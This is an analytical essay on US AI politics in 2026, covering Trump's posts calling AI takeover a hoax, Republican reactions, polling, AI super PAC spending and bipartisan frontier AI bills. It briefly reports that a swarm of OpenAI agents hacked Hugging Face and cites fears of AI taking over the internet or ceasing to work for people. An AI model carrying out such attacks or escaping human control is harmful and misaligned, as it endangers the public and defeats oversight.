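Inglis's career shows why persuading voters may not be enough. He had proposed a carbon tax, and in 2010 he lost a Republican primary runoff in South Carolina by roughly 70% to 30%. Conservatives were angry with him for other reasons too, including his vote for the 2008 bank bailout. But his defeat could make other Republicans in Congress cautious about climate policy even if they didn't know which vote had caused it. Shifting opinion among all Republicans by a few points would not protect a member from the smaller and more committed group that votes in primaries.

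David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) that state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and that Republicans did so more than Democrats.

Telling legislators what their constituents think has had mixed results. In a 2011 study, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators poll results from their own districts about a spending proposal that was coming to a vote. Those legislators became more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 American legislators access to a website showing opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterward.

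The New Mexico legislators had an upcoming vote, which may explain the difference. A poll of a senator's own state just before a vote on AI testing might therefore influence the senator more than another national survey. But such a poll can't help while leaders keep AI bills from reaching a floor vote, as they did in Utah and Florida.

Advocates can also go to politicians directly. Kremer was meeting members of Congress in late July, and the AI Policy Network pays professional lobbyists to do so. Kremer told Transformer that "the president can be moved on issues", and as long as Republican leaders defer to Trump, persuading him may matter more than persuading many Republican voters. But his opinion can also undo any outside group's work. Allen told Woolf that "people look to politicians for social proof", and far more Republicans listen to Trump than to Humans First.

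## Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026 and the Republican response

On September 14, 2026, Trump posted that the danger of an AI takeover was a hoax. Until then, Republicans could support AI regulation without feeling much at odds with the president, who had signed an order on AI testing in June. The posts were a real-world test of whether a party leader's cue can change opinion on AI, but their effect is much harder to isolate than it would be in an experiment, because Trump posted amid a run of alarming news and other Republicans contradicted him within days.

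### The warnings and Trump's reply

Alarm about AI had been growing since July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A few days before Trump's posts, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at roughly 10%. On September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He pointed to the July attack and to AI's growing ability to build its own successors, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months.

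Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government's help with international coordination, a narrower request than one for new rules at home.

Trump answered on Monday in a series of posts, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He also phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, during a live interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

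*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump's posts accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. That made the posts a party cue as well as an opinion about technology, because Republicans who had never thought about an AI takeover already knew what Trump's supporters were meant to think of the other items.

Most of the warnings Trump was answering had come from executives, however, and Elon Musk was among those calling for more oversight. In early October, Republicans viewed Musk favorably by a margin of 31 points, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). But 83% of Americans did not know who Amodei was, so many Republicans probably heard about his essay only through Trump's attack on it, if at all.

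The week before the posts, David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Open models take business from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI because anyone can download them, often for free. On this view, the warnings were financially motivated, since safety rules might burden the makers of open models more than those companies.

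Trump's posts instead suggested that regulation would ruin the leading companies. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules could hardly both enrich and bankrupt these companies. Sacks can reply that executives expect the rules to hurt their rivals more, but he would have a harder time explaining why they would ask to slow down the frontier models that give them their lead.

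Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump on September 15. "We've all seen this movie before," he said of the alarm, noting that the election was 49 days away. He interpreted the posts narrowly, as saying only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That is compatible even with the Anthropic researcher's estimate, which left a roughly 90% chance of survival. Under Johnson's interpretation, Republicans could side with the president and still worry about hackers or jobs, without committing to do anything about either.

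On September 19, 2026, Trump listed "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left Dumocrats", according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026). He also promised an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force and a new AI czar.

### The Republicans who disagreed

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis said that anyone telling the president the risks were a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. John Kennedy of Louisiana raised "the Terminator risk", the possibility of AI becoming something like an independent species that no longer worked for people. Representatives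 Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually stay close to Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

The dozen Republican members of Congress who contradicted Trump seven weeks before an election showed some nerve, but they were less than 5% of the Republicans in Congress, and those willing to talk to a reporter about this were probably the most worried. They agreed only that the danger was real. Josh Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York went further and said that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI, and Hawley already had a bill with Richard Blumenthal to evaluate advanced systems.

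Raw Story named four Republican senators (Cramer, Tillis, Kennedy and Hawley). That is the number of Republican votes a united Democratic caucus will need to end a filibuster from January. But Tillis is retiring, and Kennedy's belief in "the Terminator risk" does not commit him to any particular law. The senators' support for a law wasn't tested in September, because the House left that week until after the election. Just before leaving, the House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs, which did not address the dangers Amodei described.

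Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for senator in Michigan, took a clearer position than most of the lawmakers. He called for a "national security framework" and for slowing AI development so that the government could catch up. He also wanted a one-year halt to new data centers in his state, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's comments against Rogers, saying that he would put "whatever Donald Trump wants over you".

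El-Sayed's attack was obvious, but it points to a difficulty for left-right coalitions in an election year. A Republican who breaks with Trump on AI may anger Trump's supporters, and Democrats still have good reason to tie that Republican to Trump.

Other Republicans differed from Trump on politically safer issues. Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, promoted his lawsuits against social media companies and called for limits on chatbots that talk to children, but did not take a position on the dangers of frontier AI. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for the utilities they use. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that data center companies had dug their own grave. Opposing a data center because its neighbors do is safer for a candidate than calling for slowing frontier AI, which requires saying that the president is wrong about it.

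### How the posts could show up in polls

The best evidence would come from asking the same people the same question just before and just after September 14. If the posts changed Republicans' views, Republicans who had heard of them should have changed their answers more than those who had not. Weaker evidence would come from asking two similar samples the same question, one before and one after, and reporting each party separately. A change among Republicans alone would suggest Trump's influence, while a change in both parties could come from the week's news.

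The main polls of that autumn fail even the weaker test. The New York Times and Siena College, for example, surveyed 1,503 likely voters and found that 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centers for AI. The Times reported the poll on September 15, so most of the interviews must have preceded the posts. The poll is good evidence against Trump's claim that Democrats had invented the backlash. But it is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the word "hoax", because someone can oppose a data center over electricity prices and also think that an AI takeover is nonsense.

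It is hard to tell whether POLITICO's September poll reflects reactions to the posts, because it was published on September 16 and some people may have answered before Trump posted. The poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). They were split on whether to slow down to reduce that risk if the United States might fall behind as a result, and Trump's voters especially wanted to keep the lead. Trump's argument about China may have persuaded more people than his claim that the danger was invented.

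Several polls cover only the public as a whole, which can hide opposite shifts in the two parties. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64% of likely voters surveyed on September 16, 17 and 20 said the government needed to regulate AI, compared with 61% in March, so there is no sign of a general turn against regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October, most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new rules, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

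### Whether Republicans became less worried

Pollsters asked whether AI was developing too fast both before and after the posts, so this question comes closest to showing a trend. Around the start of June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*). By late July, that had fallen to 56% (YouGov, *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*). In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC from September 24 to 28, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

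The parties seem to have moved apart, but most of the Republican decline came between June and July, before Trump had called anything about AI takeover a hoax. The remaining six points or so could easily come from differences between the polls. AP-NORC uses a randomly recruited panel, while YouGov relies on people who volunteer for surveys. About a tenth of YouGov's respondents gave none of the three main answers, while almost all of AP-NORC's gave one of them.

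In another June survey, reported in YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said AI was moving too fast. This survey is closer to AP-NORC's in one respect, because nearly everyone chose an answer. If the two are comparable, the Republican share fell by about 18 points over the summer and the Democratic share hardly changed. This is the strongest hint in the polls that Republicans became less worried, but the comparison spans three months, and the July survey suggests that much of the change came early.

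| Interviews | Pollster | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% |
| June | YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 68% | 77% |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 56% | 68% |
| September 24–28 | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters |

Much of the gap between left and right in late September 2026 was probably older than Trump's posts, so the gap does not by itself show that he caused it. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By mid-September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, and the rise among liberals came too early for the posts to explain it. A few days later, 53% of Democrats but only 29%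 of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked the same question in two surveys a few weeks apart. In September, 47% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 48% unfavorably. On October 1–5, 54% viewed it favorably and 39% unfavorably, a 16-point rise in net favorability. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, chance alone could move net favorability by about 13 points, so the rise was probably real but may have been much smaller.

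Trump's posts could have caused some of the rise in Republicans' favorability toward AI, if the September interviews took place before he posted. But Republicans had been just as favorable in December 2025, at 55% to 38%, so September may have been a brief dip during a bad month for AI. Favorability also rose among older men of all parties, by even more than among Republicans. And people who like AI may still want it regulated, as Republicans had shown earlier in the year.

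### What Republicans thought of Trump's policy

In a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, immediately after the posts, 73% of Republicans chose safety as their top priority for AI and 18% chose innovation. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, although 77% approved of his performance as president.

These results come from *Trump and AI* (2026), which does not identify its pollster or sponsor. Its sample description nearly matches the one in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which also had 1,007 likely voters. That suggests the institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, was responsible, but the resemblance is weak evidence because Demand Progress has published a poll in a very similar layout. Until someone takes responsibility for the survey, it can only support what other polls show.

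The 73% is at least plausible. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of Republicans had put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. *Trump and AI* let people say they were not sure, and excluding them raises the September figure to 80%. The two questions were worded differently, so the comparison does not show that Republican support for safety had grown, but it also gives no evidence that the posts had reduced it.

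Only 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's AI policy and 42% were not sure, so the 40% does not amount to a revolt. Asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 28% of Republicans said safety and 30% did not know. Many of them had probably not heard about the posts or had not connected them with policy. A survey taken a day or two later could therefore miss an effect that appeared once conservative broadcasters had repeated the message for a few weeks.

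By late September, Republicans still had not rallied behind their party on AI. Only about half told AP-NORC that it was the party better able to handle the issue, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither party was. Even after Trump's posts, most Republicans agreed with most Democrats that the government should keep AI under human control.

Among the public as a whole, disapproval of Trump's handling of AI ranged from 52% in *Trump and AI* and in Navigator Research's October poll to 67% in AP-NORC's. The 15-point difference does not mean that opinion shifted that much within two weeks, because 29% of respondents to *Trump and AI* were not sure. A November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters found that 56% disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

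The polls show no sign that the posts reduced Republican support for regulation. The posts may have had a smaller effect, making some Republicans less worried about the pace of AI or more favorable toward the technology. They may also have prevented Republican support for regulation from growing during the month.

### The accord with the companies

The polls gave Trump a reason to be seen acting on AI before the election. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, and voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%. In a separate Quinnipiac poll of adults, published the next day as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

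On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. They agreed to voluntary measures, including outside assessments of their models and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Trump argued that the companies should "self-regulate". He also signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the agreement is officially called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

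For two months the accord had no public deadlines. On December 3 the White House said that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

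One can read this as a change of position, because Trump endorsed outside checks on the companies two weeks after saying that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. The deadlines also make the promise easier to test, because after December 31 anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

The case that Trump was avoiding legislation is stronger. The measures were explicitly a substitute for federal rules, and he announced them five weeks before an election in which AI was hurting his party. The companies' commitments are promises to the president, so missing a deadline would not break the law. The first deadline falls three days before the new Congress convenes, so the White House will be able to tell Democrats that the companies already have safety teams and auditors.

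Trump may also have been more consistent than either reading suggests. In his September 14 posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. In June the Commerce Department had forced the company to withdraw its two best models. He seems willing to restrain AI companies as long as he decides when and how, and the accord suits that preference better than a law would. But if Trump lost interest, nobody else could hold the companies to the accord, and his successor could abandon it.

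The accord could still help supporters of a law. A Republican senator who wants mandatory audits can now say that Trump and the largest companies have accepted audits in principle. Opponents can reply that this acceptance makes a law unnecessary. Their reply will be more convincing if the auditors can examine models before release and publish what they find, and much less convincing if the companies choose friendly auditors and keep the results private.

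## Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of AI donors had already been spending on the 2026 elections for months when Trump called an AI takeover a hoax. One, Leading the Future, wants few rules for AI companies, and the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Both set up separate committees for Republicans and Democrats, presumably because neither can get the federal law it wants from one party alone.

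### Two networks that work in both parties

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate voted down the moratorium. It wants a single national AI rulebook that overrides state laws. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, according to *Leading the Future*, a Citation Needed profile based on federal filings. White (2026) recalled in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that Fairshake quickly took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat in 2024.

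Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four supplied nearly all of the $75.1 million that Citation Needed found in the lead committee's filings. Koltai (2026) put the total at $125 million in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a figure the group has also used. The lower total fits the accounts better, because the committee had spent about $52 million by early November and the network ended the election with just over $20 million. The higher total may include unpaid pledges.

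Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation heads Public First's Democratic committee, and former congressman Chris Stewart heads its Republican one. The committees' parent organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but outsiders cannot check that against federal filings.

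Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In announcing the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either one to influence an election. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and leave more of other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million to super PACs in Public First Action's network, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The profile also says critics suspect the company wants rules that would help its own business.

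Federal filings show how each network divided its spending between the parties. The Public First totals stop in late October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic committee | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican committee | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
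| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.8 million |

More than half of Public First's money went to one Democrat in New York. In its other races, it spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, whose party had fewer supporters of AI safety.

### Three primaries

Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. When he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Super PACs linked to Anthropic spent $19.3 million supporting him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39.1% of the vote to his 35%.

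Think Big's early ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works with the immigration agency ICE, although one of Palantir's founders had given money to Leading the Future. Other ads mentioned AI but did not argue against regulating it. According to Wieder in *'I got crushed'*, Think Big pointed out that the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had once supported Bores, and asked whether that was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". Bores's supporters praised him for writing the RAISE Act, and the network that opposed him evidently also thought that Manhattan Democrats wanted AI safety.

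Leading the Future deserves little credit for the result. Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not keep the nomination from someone who cared about the issue.

In Texas's 10th district, an open and safely Republican seat, American Mission spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Its ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad's closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, and in March he won more than half the vote against nine opponents.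 But Gober might have won without the AI money, because Trump had endorsed him, according to Club for Growth PAC, a conservative group that also supported Gober.

Public First's Republican committee spent about $1.5 million on Carlos De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran running in Texas's 35th district. He beat state representative John Lujan in a May runoff, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Koltai found that the committee's ad for him appealed to Trump supporters and did not mention AI. On his website, De La Cruz supported AI development, tighter export controls on chips and better security at AI laboratories. A China hawk could hold all of those positions without wanting companies to test their models for catastrophic risks.

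Public First sometimes settled for even less from Republicans. It spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, another Texan, who wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and promised to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws. Public First wants states to keep their authority, so Mealer was closer to Leading the Future on preemption than to Public First.

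### Why the advertisements left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that AI donors' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's money paid for both Gober's "MAGA warrior" ad and one saying a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA".

Many voters distrusted AI, which gave Leading the Future an obvious reason to keep quiet about it, but Public First had no such reason. Most Republicans were telling pollsters that the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet Public First sought their votes by praising Trump. In Utah's 3rd district, it spent almost $1 million to support Representative Celeste Maloy, and its ad quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". Carson said that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind", according to NBC News Clone's copy of the NBC News article *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026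 election*.

The choice suggests that AI gave Republican primary voters little reason to support any candidate, at least in the first half of 2026. Groups that care about Israel or cryptocurrency also advertise on other subjects, for the same reason. But most of these primaries took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and AI may have become more important to Republican voters since then.

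Public First Action did mention AI legislation in an ad supporting Marsha Blackburn in Tennessee, praising her Kids Online Safety Act and TRUMP America AI Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Even here, the group did not ask Republicans to support AI safety for its own sake, since the first bill was about children and the second had the president's name in its title.

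### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Little of that money went to the races that decided control of Congress. Five days before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

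The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won.

Republicans lost competitive races all over the country, so Graham's defeat may have had little to do with AI. SLF PAC, one of the main Republican super PACs, spent $345 million in general-election races that had been called, and only 3% of it backed winners, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. Stan also cited Fortune's count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If many voters had based their choice on AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. There were too few of these candidates to be sure, but the party label seems to have mattered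 more than AI regulation.

The best evidence that AI moved voters comes from local ballot measures, because people voted directly on data centers rather than on a party's candidate. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. That is plausible, but voting against a data center doesn't imply support for testing frontier models.

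### How money can discourage a bill's sponsors

A super PAC can affect a bill without defeating anyone. For example, a Republican in a safe seat who is considering sponsoring an AI testing bill is only likely to lose his seat in a primary, where a super PAC could spend millions on ads about immigration or his loyalty to Trump. If he thinks that sponsoring the bill has a one-in-ten chance of provoking such a campaign, and that the campaign would cut his chance of renomination by 20 percentage points, then sponsoring it lowers that chance by two points on average. If hardly any primary voters would reward him for it, he has a good reason to leave the bill to someone else. The super PAC does not have to spend anything, so its federal filings would not show its influence.

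Bores warned during his campaign that the spending against him would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". Greg Casar gave the most direct account from a sitting member of Congress, saying that consultants were telling their clients to avoid the subject of AI. Bores and Casar are both Democrats, and no Republican legislator appears to have said publicly that campaign money kept them from sponsoring an AI bill, though anyone it did deter would have little reason to admit it.

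Republicans have also had less to fear than Democrats, since Leading the Future has not spent money directly against any of them. It can still hurt a Republican by supporting his rival. In a Montana House primary, it spent $877,000 supporting Aaron Flint against Al Olszewski, who lost by 30 points. Trump had endorsed Flint, according to Fox News, so money again only partly explains the loss.

The threat is also weaker if many legislators defy it together. With $20 million, Leading the Future could pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, or about 23 as large as the one in Montana. It would struggle to punish 50 sponsors, though it could easily punish one. Republican sponsors would each face less risk if they all announced their support for a bill on the same day.

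Public First tries to reduce the fear by promising help. Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone" when they support AI safeguards. Bores lost despite a great deal of help, which may not reassure nervous Republicans. But he told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had made him, a little-known state legislator, nationally famous for wanting to regulate AI, and he lost by about four points.

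### Does the money follow candidates who already agree?

Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was to "elect kindred spirits" and not to change anyone's mind. The groups also tend to choose likely winners, so a super PAC's high win rate may reflect its choice of safe races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

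The order of events supports Roberts. Ted Cruz was attacking AI regulation in 2024, and House Republicans passed the moratorium three months before Leading the Future was founded in August 2025, so the group's money cannot explain either. But AI companies and their executives had other ways to buy influence. They started spending heavily on politics in late 2024, focusing on Trump's incoming administration, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center campaigns for limits on political money, but its timeline suggests that the industry's influence began before August 2025.

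Money can also matter by influencing who wins, even if no politician changes position. In an open, safely Republican district, the primary decides which Republican will vote on AI bills, possibly for decades. Roberts replied that new members have little power and that party majorities and committee assignments matter more.

The November results may have made lawmakers less afraid of the industry. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. White thinks much of such groups' power depends on lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened it. This is more encouraging for Democrats than for Republicans, because the crypto groups did best in primaries, which are the elections that Republicans in safe seats worry about. Of the $48.5 million the groups spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million supported the winning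 side.

Neither AI network appears to have announced a budget or a list of targets for 2028. Leading the Future has $20 million left, and one of its largest donors is Brockman of OpenAI, but his colleague Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Carson has promised that Public First will keep supporting politicians who want safeguards. Public First Action does not have to disclose how much of its $80 million is left, so a Republican considering whether to rely on that promise cannot easily find out whether the group has the money to keep it.

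## Bipartisan AI safety bills in Congress, 2023–2026

Some members of Congress sponsored AI bills despite fear of AI super PACs. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis 2026). At least five efforts to regulate frontier AI had leaders from both parties, but none had reached a floor vote in either chamber by early December. The sponsors usually agreed that someone outside the companies should check the most powerful models, but had much more trouble agreeing on what should happen to state laws.

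### Preemption as the price of federal rules

In most of the negotiations, the bargain was that Republicans would accept federal rules for frontier AI if Democrats let those rules override state laws. Republicans who dislike regulation could defend the bill as replacing many sets of rules with one. Democrats would get federal rules that no later governor or state legislature could weaken.

By 2026, however, Democrats had state laws to protect. California and New York had passed frontier AI laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers that one federal proposal could override. Those laws already help people in other states, because a safety plan that a company publishes in California is just as useful to a reader in Texas. A federal copy would add less than it seems to, and Trump's officials would be in charge of enforcing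 it.

In its opening offer, a set of legislative recommendations published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI, though states could still protect children, prosecute fraud and decide where data centers go. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. The recommendations also covered copyright, electricity bills and censorship, but they did not include mandatory testing, audits or incident reports for frontier models. Democrats would have given up the country's only frontier AI laws and received almost no federal regulation of frontier AI in return.

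### Hawley and Blumenthal: from licenses to tests

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal started earlier than anyone else and never asked for preemption of state laws. In September 2023, several weeks before Biden's executive order, they published a framework for an independent agency that would license companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. The framework would also have let people harmed by AI sue the companies and barred the companies from using Section 230 as a defense. The senators never turned this outline into a bill. It would have been hard to get other Republicans to support it, since a new agency and new lawsuits are two of the things they resist most.

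Two years later the senators proposed a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which already oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to submit information about advanced systems before deploying them, according to the senators' announcement (Capitol Releases, 2025). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Officials could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and a company that deployed a model without taking part in the program would owe at least $1 million a day.

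This is weaker than a license, because a company that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) justifies the program by citing AI's advance toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". It also lists civil liberties among the things at risk, along with healthy labor markets, which fits Hawley's interest in jobs.

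The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had opposed Hawley over the moratorium. A year later, it still had not received a vote. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to demand one. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, as quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The leaders did not schedule a vote.

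Solender pointed out that the parties now cooperate most often during crises. After the COVID-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. But Joe Biden was president then and wanted to sign those laws. In September 2026 the president was calling the danger a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson was warning Congress not to "smother American innovation".

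Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also had little to attract Republicans outside the populist right. It would give officials access to companies' most valuable secrets without exempting those companies from any state law. A Republican who agreed with Hawley about the danger could still think the bill was a bad deal for American industry.

### Obernolte and Trahan: three years without state rules

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

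The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. Companies that did not comply could have faced civil penalties and injunctions. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes these duties as a nationwide extension of the best state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers.

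In return, Congress would have overridden some state laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained that the preemption clause focused on laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The clause was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it targeted the kind of state law that AI safety groups cared about most.

Those groups immediately attacked the draft. Brad Carson of ARI said it would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax, and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's bipartisanship and its focus on catastrophe and loss of control, but he also opposed preemption. Steinhauser is a conservative, so the opposition was not limited to Democrats.

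Some Democrats were just as hostile. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Lieu had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte two years earlier, so he did not object on principle to working with Obernolte.

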